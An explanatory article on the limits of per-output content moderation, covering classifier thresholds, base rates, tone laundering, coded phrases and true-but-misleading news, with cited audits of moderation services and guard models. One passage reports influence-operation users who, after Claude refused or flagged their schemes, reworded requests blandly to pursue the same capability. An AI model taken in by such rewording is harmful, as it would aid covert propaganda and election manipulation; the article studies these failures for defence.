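# Harmful content made of harmless pieces, and the limits of moderating one output at a time

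## How moderation of single outputs works

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, messages and images an online service will carry and, more recently, which answers an AI system may give. People cannot check that much material, so platforms rely on software. The software usually does per-output moderation, which means it allows, blocks or flags each post, message or model output by looking at that item alone. This works well for much of what people want removed, but poorly for harm that is spread across many messages or accounts, or that depends on how someone uses an ordinary text.

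Suppose a newspaper asks a chatbot to translate a paragraph of news from Russian into French for its foreign pages. The paragraph reports a cut in heating subsidies. A covert propaganda office then sends the same request for a website it runs that poses as a French local paper. The office likes the story because it is gloomy. The chatbot returns the same translation both times, and the translation is true and contains nothing rude. The two cases differ only in how the translation is used.

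Requests for ordinary work such as translation and editing can serve a harmful campaign. Doppelganger, a Russian network that the US Treasury has linked to the Kremlin, used AI to translate articles from Russian into English and French, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The network runs an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shape opinion that hides who is behind it or what they want. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes four accounts that used the company's model Claude as an editing desk for Russian state media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translation, modifying code and creating websites in a "gray zone", because such requests can be innocent or abusive depending on their context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour and give less weight to any isolated exchange.

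### From a text to an action

OpenAI also runs a free moderation service that developers can use to check text and images, and it works in a typical way. The developer submits an item, and a classifier, which is a model that scores items for each category of harm, returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, lists categories for harassment, hate, illicit advice (such as "how to shoplift"), self-harm, sexual content and violence, with separate entries for graver forms such as threats, sexual content involving minors, and graphic injury. Each score measures the model's confidence that the item belongs in the category, not how bad the item is.

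The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for harassment. The service marks violence as present and graphic violence as absent, and sets an overall flag. The developer then decides what to do, and may hide the picture, send it to a human reviewer, or take action against the account that posted it. OpenAI advises treating the scores as "signals" for the developer's own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. This is sensible, since a film magazine would want a picture that a site for small children would not. A chatbot's refusal can also set off the flag because it mentions the thing the chatbot refuses to help with.

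None of the thirteen categories covers deception or propaganda, so the translated news story would presumably score close to zero on all of them. Adding one that did would not help much, because the propaganda office's paragraph and the newspaper's would get the same score.

Between the score and the action stands a threshold. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, write the rule in a form that fits most systems:

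flag the item if P(violation | content, policy) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The Meta team sets it using a batch of test items to reach a target for precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules), recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags), or cost. Lowering τ catches more violations but usually flags more acceptable items too. An acceptable item or account that the system flags is a false positive.

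The right threshold for flagging content depends on what happens after it is flagged. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes several arrangements at Google. A filter that removes harmless items from a review queue needs high recall, because no human will look at what it removes. High precision matters more when a system acts on dangerous posts without waiting for a reviewer. In a trial on a live queue covering more than twenty policies, a language model found 95.1% of the violating content and could settle 41.5% of the queue by itself. This would save reviewers a lot of work but miss about one violation in twenty.

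The trade-off also appears at the scale of a whole platform, though less clearly. After Meta loosened its enforcement in 2025, it reported half as many moderation mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the same reports showed more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta had also rewritten some of its rules at the same time, which changed what counted as a mistake, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing thresholds.

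When a newer model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has often settled the verdict by the time the score is taken. Liu and colleagues found that the scores then cluster near 0 and 1. Moving the threshold therefore has little effect. They address this by running the model several times on the same item and averaging the results.

### Fixed categories and written policies

OpenAI's thirteen categories are fixed because of how developers build such classifiers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the traditional method. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a model on the labels. The model learns the rules from the labelled examples rather than from the guidelines themselves, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. This is slow. At Meta, according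 to Liu and colleagues, expert reviewers need a couple of months of preparation and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

A newer type of classifier takes the written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that receive a policy and an item, reason about how the policy applies to the item, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, can write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating, try it, and edit it the same afternoon.

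A model that reads a policy is flexible but takes more computing time. Inside OpenAI, small, fast classifiers first pick out content that touches a sensitive field such as biology or self-harm, and the slower policy-reading model reviews only that content. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still be more accurate than the policy-reading model.

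Palla and colleagues warn that putting a policy in bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing its punctuation, can change a model's decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes the same instability and tries to avoid it by comparing each new item with cases already decided and counting their outcomes as votes. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that policies in prompts are not stable enough by themselves and need testing and governance.

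A written policy lets a developer classify content by a wider range of criteria, but it adds no information to the item being classified. One of OpenAI's examples is a product-review site that wants to screen out reviews that look fake. The model can detect stock phrases and odd enthusiasm, but it can't determine from the review alone whether the reviewer bought the product.

### Windows

Somebody who wanted to know about the kettle would check the order history. That would widen the "window", which is everything the moderator looks at when it decides. The table lists the possible windows from narrowest to widest, with invented details of what each might reveal about the propaganda office.

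| Window | What the moderator looks at | What might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One post, message or model answer | A sound translation of a true story |
| Conversation | The whole exchange with one user | A follow-up request for an invented byline |
| Account | One user's history | Four hundred translations in a month, all on the same few grievances |
| Network | Several accounts together | Five accounts translating the same stories within minutes of one another |
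| Whole population of use | All traffic on the service | A jump in translations from one outlet, with no single account standing out |

Real systems mix these categories. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper is for judging one piece of content, but it also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. OpenAI's policy-reading models accept whole chats as well as single messages. Moderating across accounts also requires linking, which means establishing that several outputs or accounts belong to the same actor.

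Moderation that reviews more of a user's activity at once usually carries a heavier penalty. A user loses a single message if that message is wrongly judged, but can lose access to the service if the whole account is. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and 35,000 appeals.

### False positives and base rates

Malicious accounts can be very rare, and rarity does strange things to a detector that looks accurate on paper. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious. This share is the base rate. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts:

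- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them;
- 999,900 are not, and it flags 9,999 of those;
- of the 10,089 flagged accounts, 90 are malicious, which is about 0.9%.

In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the malicious share of flagged accounts is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every malicious account would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

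The same detector works fairly well when its target is common. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users at the end of 2025. At that base rate, if the detector caught 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones, about 83% of its flags would be correct.

A flag for something rare is a reason to investigate further, but a poor reason to ban anyone. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 10,089 flagged accounts would take one analyst most of a working year. A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In that case, running another detector with the same error rates on only the flagged accounts would leave about 181 accounts, of which 81 (45%) would be malicious. In practice, two detectors tend to wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent customers, so the gain is smaller.

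Base rates also explain how two very different error figures from the same company can both be true. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. The first figure is based on the share of enforcement actions that were mistakes, while the second is a share of everything posted, nearly all of which is fine. With hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter, a rate just under 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Meta's *Precision metric* acknowledges that the people who label samples for the precision figure sometimes err and that the figure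 covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

### Misread text and missing information

Moderators can recognise much harmful content from a single item, such as a threat to kill a named person, instructions for self-harm or a string of slurs, and can act on it without checking the account's history. Classifiers are good at detecting such content. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that screen the inputs and outputs of AI models in their benchmark, *BELLS-O*. The best systems detected 93–96% of harmful requests and responses, most of them with false-positive rates below 1%. One small specialised model detected 94.9% of the harmful requests with no false positives.

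Those results are on easy material, though, since the benchmark leaves out borderline content and real traffic. It also contains only 300 harmless requests. Even if none of them are flagged, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 1%, the rate at which false alarms far outnumbered the ninety malicious accounts above.

Borderline cases look more like this comment from the Google data, which Thomas and colleagues paraphrase: "Bro you better apologize, you messed with wrong people." Google's reviewers let it stand. The comment is banter between friends, but a threat if it comes from a stranger who has found out where the recipient lives.

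A classifier can miss harmful content for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The harm may be evident from the text, in which case a careful reader would catch it and a better model might too. Or the text may not contain the information that makes it harmful. Better training doesn't help in that case, because identical texts get identical scores. Someone has to examine more than the single output to find the missing information, or deal with the harm by other means. Outputs of this kind are individually benign, meaning that they are acceptable under the rules when judged alone, whatever they contribute to in combination or in use.

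Four mechanisms cause most of the trouble, and they fall on different sides of that line. Tone mostly causes misreading, because a text can be rewritten in courteous prose that still expresses contempt for a group of people but contains none of the words a classifier associates with abuse. Framing, which is the selection, emphasis and juxtaposition of statements, falls on both sides, because a careful reader can notice a slanted arrangement of true facts but cannot find in the text the facts that its writer left out. Aggregation combines acceptable items, over time or across accounts or sources, into something harmful, and the evidence is spread across items that a per-output system never examines together. Context is the problem in the heating-subsidy story, where the harm depends on who asked for the translation and where it will run, neither of which appears in the French paragraph.

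## Harmful meaning in polite language

Many classifiers miss politely worded contempt because of what they learn from labelled examples. Comments from the open internet that contain slurs or insults are usually labelled "harmful", so a classifier can get most of the labels right by learning which words are hostile, without learning much about what a comment claims.

In this example, a crude classifier judges three sentences about an invented people, the Orlish, by adding up one weight per word. The sum starts at −3 because most comments are harmless. Each swear word adds 2, and the name "Orlish" adds 1 because it sometimes appears in abuse. "Respect" and "gifts" each subtract 1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5.

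| Sentence | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn, those bloody Orlish bakers have sold out of plum cake again." | −3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 | Flagged |
| "Keep the bloody Orlish out of the polling station." | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 0.50 | Flagged |
| "With respect for the gifts our Orlish neighbours bring, voting is best left to older families." | −3 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | 0.02 | Allowed |

The complaint about the cake is rude but harmless, yet it gets the highest score. The last sentence denies the Orlish a vote, just as the second does, but gets the lowest score. It restates the second sentence through tone laundering, which means rewording a harmful message in polite, neutral or academic language to remove its warning signs while keeping its meaning.

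Real classifiers do better than this because they process words in combination. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model of modest size, on 20,000 reader comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 94% of them correctly, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 92%, because only 316 of the comments were toxic. RoBERTa missed 120 of those 316 and flagged 118 harmless comments.

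Dhara and Sheth then estimated how much each word had contributed to individual verdicts. Their main method used Shapley values, which credit each word with its average effect on the score. When the model caught a toxic comment, most of the credit went to open insults and emotional words. A single swear word or political term was sometimes enough to cause a false alarm. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In the toxic comments the model missed, the hostility was indirect or rhetorical and no word stood out. A second method spread the credit over more of the sentence, so the model did use some context. The analysis rests on selected examples from one briefly trained model, and it explains the reliance on individual words better than it measures how common that reliance is.

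### Audits of moderation services

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to test for this problem. It contrasts hateful sentences with harmless ones that share their vocabulary. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the first four systems tested handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. Presumably the systems' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs.

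ToxiGen followed in 2022 with machine-written sentences that disparage a group indirectly. One is phrased as a research finding that the melanin in people's skin correlates with their worth. This is implicit hate, which is hostility towards a group expressed without slurs, threats or open insults. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard classifiers did worse on such sentences than on explicit hate.

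In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies that sell moderation had since learned from these tests. They sent over five million queries to five commercial services during 2024, using four collections of text that each had roughly equal amounts of hateful and harmless material. The table compares ToxiGen with Civil Comments, a collection of longer reader comments in which the hostility is mostly explicit.

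| Service | Hateful texts missed: Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed: ToxiGen | Harmless texts flagged: Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
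| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 20.9% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

Every service missed more of the implicit material. Amazon's miss rate rose more than sixfold. Google's looks low only because its service flagged such a large share of all content. OpenAI's 33.2% may be too low. The paper also reports that its accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, which on a balanced collection would mean it missed about 54%, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

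ToxiGen is partly synthetic, but the services also missed between 22% and 55% of a collection of real posts that express stereotypes. Odd machine-written prose therefore can't be the only reason for their misses.

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen partly because of the threshold used. It would still score a hateful sentence from the dataset higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. A website could catch more of the hateful sentences by lowering its threshold, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

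Hartmann and colleagues also reviewed more than a thousand of the misses by hand. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of them to implicit hate, 8% to 15% to unfamiliar or paraphrased names for the group, and 4% to 9% to positive words. "Lucky", "health", "brave" and "respect" lowered scores, much as "respect" and "gifts" did for the Orlish. In another 7% to 12% of the misses, they disagreed with the label and judged the sentence not hateful, so the true miss rates are probably a little lower than the table suggests. The companies may also have improved their services since 2024.

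In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania asked whether moderation systems agree with one another. They built 1.3 million sentences from templates, covering 125 groups, and gave them to seven systems. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Much of what a platform removes therefore depends on its choice of supplier.

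Fasching and Lelkes use "implicit hate" to mean compliments that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". This is nearly the reverse of contempt in courteous language, so their comparison is less informative about polite hostility than its section on "implicit hate" would suggest. For racial slurs in such sentences, especially those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 and above, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.14 or less.

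Fasching and Lelkes's sentences praising extremists come closer to tone laundering. OpenAI's service gave warm remarks about members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score of 0.03, and Mistral's gave them more than 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, though many moderators would want to see those posts. The researchers infer that OpenAI's service responds to the sentiment of the sentence and Mistral's to the name of the group. A system could do either without working out what the sentence claims. The study did not compare the scores with people's judgements, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers are now doing so.

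### Coded phrases

Suppose that people who dislike the Orlish start calling them "the plum people". The sentence "The plum people are buying up our street" then contains no slur, no insult and no name that appeared in a classifier's training data. Readers who know the phrase can understand the sentence on its own, but others could mistake it for a remark about fruit sellers, however carefully they read it. Recognizing a phrase of this kind, often called a dog whistle, therefore takes both interpretation and information that the sentence doesn't contain. That information is general knowledge of how the phrase is used, not a fact about the particular post.

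Knowledge of a coded phrase's hateful meaning spreads. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, and notes that simple classifiers work well once a meaning has become public knowledge. A code that everybody knows is in effect a slur, and developers can add it to the training data, but the people who use it can meanwhile switch to another code.

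Language models are trained on a wide range of text, so they may recognize a code that no annotator has labelled. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has a language model write background information about a post, which a conventional classifier then uses to decide whether the post is hateful. The paper first tests this method on Latent Hatred, a 2021 collection of implicitly hateful Twitter posts.

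Written policies can also explicitly cover harmful meaning in polite language. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which tests language models as judges of toxicity, covers coded language, dog whistles and "seemingly neutral statements" that marginalise a group. A model will still have trouble applying the policy to a coded phrase it has never seen, such as "the plum people". Models can also misinterpret familiar words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, frequently misread hateful metaphors.

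### Harmless speech that resembles abuse

Judging by words also produces the opposite error. If most training comments that mention the Orlish are abusive, the weight on the name might rise from 1 to 4. "My grandmother was Orlish" would then score 0.73, and the classifier would flag it.

Real training data can be this lopsided. In HateXplain, one of the four collections in the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing neutral names for minorities were labeled "hate speech". When they changed only the group named in a sentence, swapping in "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The worst result was on ToxiGen, where Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

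Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured this error directly. For each group they divided the false-positive rate on harmless text about that group by the rate on all harmless text:

suppression of group i = FPR(i) / FPR(all)

A value of 1 means the system treats text about the group like any other text, and a value of 2 means it wrongly flags such text twice as often. The study tested five services on seven collections, including plot summaries of films and television programmes, whose age ratings independently indicated what was acceptable. The services wrongly flagged text too often for seven of the nine groups, all except Christians and straight people.

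The reasons for flagging differed by group and followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about gay people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. However, Proebsting and colleagues found fewer such errors in the longer texts typical of generative AI than in short comments.

Annotators also contribute to the problem. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so some of the hostility they had perceived was not in the text. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could also reverse a language model's verdict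 on the same content, though less often in larger models.

Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. The moderator in the Orlish example would have to lower it from 0.5 to below 0.02 to catch the polite sentence about voting. "The Orlish bakery opens at nine" scores 0.12 even with the original weights, so the moderator would remove that sentence too.

### Softening, accidental and deliberate

Tone laundering can happen without anyone intending it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected about 23,000 sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused outright only 232 times in about 70,000 attempts. In one case it replaced a homophobic slur, used as a form of address, with "individual".

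Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Only 16% of the sentences they considered taboo were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 52% had become informal. Paraphrasing also made 59% of the derogatory sentences informal or polite. The model rarely made a mild sentence harsher.

Softening the language is often an improvement, because removing a slur removes the harm when the slur was the only harmful part. When the claim itself is harmful, the harm remains. Given "Keep the bloody Orlish out of the polling station", a model that softens language would probably drop "bloody" and keep the proposal, and the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.12. Ferrara and colleagues measured the tone of the paraphrases but did not test how much of the meaning survived, so how often this happens is unknown. Newer models may also behave differently.

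Other people deliberately soften their wording after a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions two cases, both in influence operations that the company shut down. In one, a user had Claude help with a scheme for scoring journalists' articles. When Claude flagged the scheme's political weighting, the user gave that part a neutral label and kept the scoring. In the other, Claude refused several requests from the builder of an election-manipulation platform, who then negotiated blander wording and kept working towards the same capability.

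Anthropic doesn't report how often rewording succeeds, but the cases show that a reworded request can reveal little of its purpose. Anyone who saw the refused version beside its replacement would recognise the scheme, while the replacement alone could pass for an ordinary staff appraisal.

### Models that read for meaning

The classifiers discussed so far are old. A large language model can follow an argument, so it might be expected to recognize a proposal to take away somebody's vote, even when it is worded respectfully. Sabadin and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by running five freely available systems on HateCheck. The systems were a list of offensive words, a conventional toxicity classifier, and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. The test cases were implicitly hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes,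 such as replies that quote abuse to condemn it.

The last column of the table gives the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The word list and the human annotators label sentences as hateful or harmless instead of scoring them, so for them the column gives the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

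| System, on English sentences | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 52.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 0.99 |

The newer systems are much better. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate, and its score of 0.87 is about three quarters of the way from the conventional classifier's to the annotators'. But at its normal threshold, it flagged more of the harmless sentences than the word list did. The larger Qwen3Guard best balanced catching hate with leaving harmless sentences alone, though it still flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

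The improvement depends heavily on language. In Arabic, the best guard model scored 0.59, against 0.56 for the conventional classifier and 0.86 for annotators, so it closed about a tenth of the gap between them. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three guard models scored 0.54, worse than the conventional classifier, and the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate. Across eleven languages and five systems, 51 of the 55 combinations scored reliably below native speakers.

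These results may understate what the best current technology can do. None of the guard models has more than about eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues tested no commercial systems and none of the leading general-purpose models. The comparison with the English annotators is also unusually demanding, because HateCheck's English version keeps only sentences on which most of them agreed. On the other hand, HateCheck has been public since 2021, and a model trained on its sentences would do better on them than on new ones. Two of the study's three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds its own safety systems.

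Guard models also still behave partly like word lists. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guard models with those of four older filters, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The guard models scored between 0.25 and 0.50 against a plain word blocklist and agreed weakly with the other three filters. Some overlap is expected because offensive words often accompany real abuse. One guard model also flagged 2,948 sentences in its toxicity and representation category that all four filters had let through, so it must do more than match words.

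Even if models read text more accurately, the question of what counts as hateful remains. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that language models often disagree markedly about the same text. People disagree too. In French, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful, and this was the only language in which all three guard models did about as well as native speakers or better.

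## True statements that mislead

The polite proposal to take away the Orlish vote still contains a harmful idea, so a good enough reader can find it. But a text can also lead people to a false belief even when every claim in it is true, and close reading helps less in that case.

Suppose a local newspaper prints this: "Police arrested an Orlish baker on Tuesday. Burglaries on Mill Street have doubled since the bakery opened." The arrest was for unpaid parking fines, and burglaries had risen from one to two. The reporter picked one arrest out of the week's forty (selection), left out the reason for it (omission), wrote "doubled" instead of "rose by one" (emphasis), and put the two facts side by side (juxtaposition). Many readers will conclude that the baker is a burglar. A fact-checker would rate both sentences true and couldn't check the accusation, because the text never states it.

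Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which classifies the ways language models disregard the truth, lists it with vague qualifiers and unverified claims. The word implies intent, but a hurried reporter could mislead readers with true statements by accident.

Automated fact-checking has the same weakness. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, describe a widely used method called FActScore, which splits a long text into single claims and looks each one up in a reliable source:

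score = supported claims / all claims

The newspaper's two sentences score 2/2. If the reporter added that the arrest was for parking fines, the false belief would be gone, but the score would still be perfect, at 3/3.

Goel, Green and colleagues, in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, cite the *Washington Post* headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but the newspaper later replaced it. To see how it misleads, suppose a town has 90,000 vaccinated adults and 10,000 unvaccinated ones. If covid kills 1 in 1,000 of the vaccinated and 5 in 1,000 of the unvaccinated, 90 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated adults die. The vaccinated make up 64% of the deaths even though the vaccine cuts the risk of dying by 80%.

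Anyone who remembers that most people had been vaccinated can tell that the headline is misleading, but nobody could learn about the parking fines from the story about the baker.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much damage misleading but unflagged stories do. Their study, which appeared in *Science* in 2024, covers the first three months of 2021, when the United States was rolling out covid vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains their starting point, which is that a post has to persuade people and also reach them:

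impact = persuasive effect × exposure

To estimate the persuasive effect, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) used randomised experiments with 18,725 participants in total. Participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and were asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for attributes such as plausibility and political leaning. One attribute reliably predicted a headline's effect: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. This held whether or not the headline was true.

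The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links that had spread widely on Facebook. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views, taken from Facebook's own data, and divided the total by the platform's roughly 233 million US users.

| | Links flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism |
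|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Predicted change in vaccination intentions, per user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

In total, unflagged links lowered vaccination intentions about 46 times as much as flagged links, which made up only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Part of the arithmetic can be checked against figures in CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota. False claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by about 1.5 points among people who saw them. Flagged links received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or one view for every 27 users. Dividing 1.5 by 27 gives an average drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published 0.05.

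The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The rest of the headline said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. If each view had an effect of 0.24 points, less than a sixth of the effect of a false claim, this one headline would have had as much effect in total as all the flagged misinformation.

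Every word of the headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But most people on social media never open the article, and readers can easily take "after" to mean "because of". When a country vaccinates millions of people within weeks, some of them will die within two weeks of their shot for unrelated reasons. The headline didn't say roughly how many such deaths to expect, which a reader needs to know before treating one as evidence that the vaccine is dangerous.

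Unflagged links may still be false, because fact-checkers can't look at everything. Sites with a poor reputation for accuracy received 5.1% of the views, far more than the 0.3% that went to flagged links, so some of the unflagged material was probably false rather than true but misleading. CIDRAP's full headline contrasts "truthful yet misleading" posts with "outright lies", but the evidence doesn't separate the two that clearly. Facebook also reduced the spread of posts that its fact-checkers had rated false, so flagged links may have received few views partly because flagging worked.

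The totals also come from a model. The researchers measured reactions to 130 headlines and predicted the rest, and people probably read a headline more attentively in a paid survey than when scrolling past it. Simple multiplication is also accurate only if a person's tenth sceptical headline has as much effect as the first. But even if the model overstated the effect of the unflagged links tenfold, they would still have done more than four times as much damage as the flagged ones.

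The data cover only links, not photos, videos or plain text posted directly on Facebook. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* therefore calls the result a lower bound. That is fair for the total, but the true ratio could be higher or lower than 46 if false claims travelled mostly in videos and memes.

A fall of 2.3 percentage points in the intention to get vaccinated, among 233 million people, amounts to about 5.4 million changed intentions. The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated without this content, which implies that only a little over half of the changed intentions affected whether someone got vaccinated. MIT Sloan describes this part of the analysis as exploratory and gives the figure as "as many as" 3 million.

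Even if the numbers are exactly right, it isn't obvious what Facebook should have done about the *Tribune* story. A healthy man had died, the CDC was investigating, and reporting such events is a newspaper's job. Vaccines do occasionally have serious side effects, and the early evidence of one would look much like this. Hiding the story would have withheld true information from people deciding about their own health, and given those who already suspected a cover-up a real example to cite. Rand acknowledges the tension between preventing harm and letting people express themselves. He advises editors to ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions", as well as whether it is false. That question is easier for an editor, who can change the headline, than for a moderator, who usually has to leave the whole story up or take it down.

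### Reliable articles in support of false stories

Unlike the *Tribune* headline, which misled people by itself, other articles mislead mainly because of how people use them. Goel and colleagues looked for such articles on Twitter in a 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* study. They collected the news articles that a panel of more than 1.6 million US users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. Earlier researchers had matched these users' accounts to voter records. The study kept the roughly 420,000 articles that at least 20 people had shared.

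They then looked for mainstream articles that appealed to people who also shared fake news (articles from outlets that regularly publish false content). For each pair of one fake and one mainstream article, they counted the users who had shared both. Two very popular articles will have many sharers in common by chance, so the co-sharing score corrects for each article's popularity. Mainstream articles in the top 1% of scores formed the co-shared group. The control group was articles from the same outlets with scores outside the top 5%. This comparison is sensible because a system that rates whole outlets would treat both groups the same.

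To compare what the articles said, the researchers used software that reduces sentences to who did what to whom. It turns a sentence about vaccines killing over 100,000 American children a year into the label "vaccine kill people" and groups that sentence with similar ones. The researchers built a library of more than 27,000 such labels from recurring fake-news stories and from claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

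The co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 labels from the library, compared with 0.58 for the controls. These labels made up 2.2% of all the labels in a co-shared article, compared with 1.3% in a control. Right-leaning articles generally contained more of them, but after adjusting for the politics of each article's audience, the co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one.

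These differences are modest. The percentages vary so much between articles (the standard deviations are 4.2 and 3.3) that the two groups mostly overlap, so a moderator could not use the measure to pick out individual articles. One comparison, which used broad labels from fact-checked claims and only the most trustworthy outlets, showed no difference.

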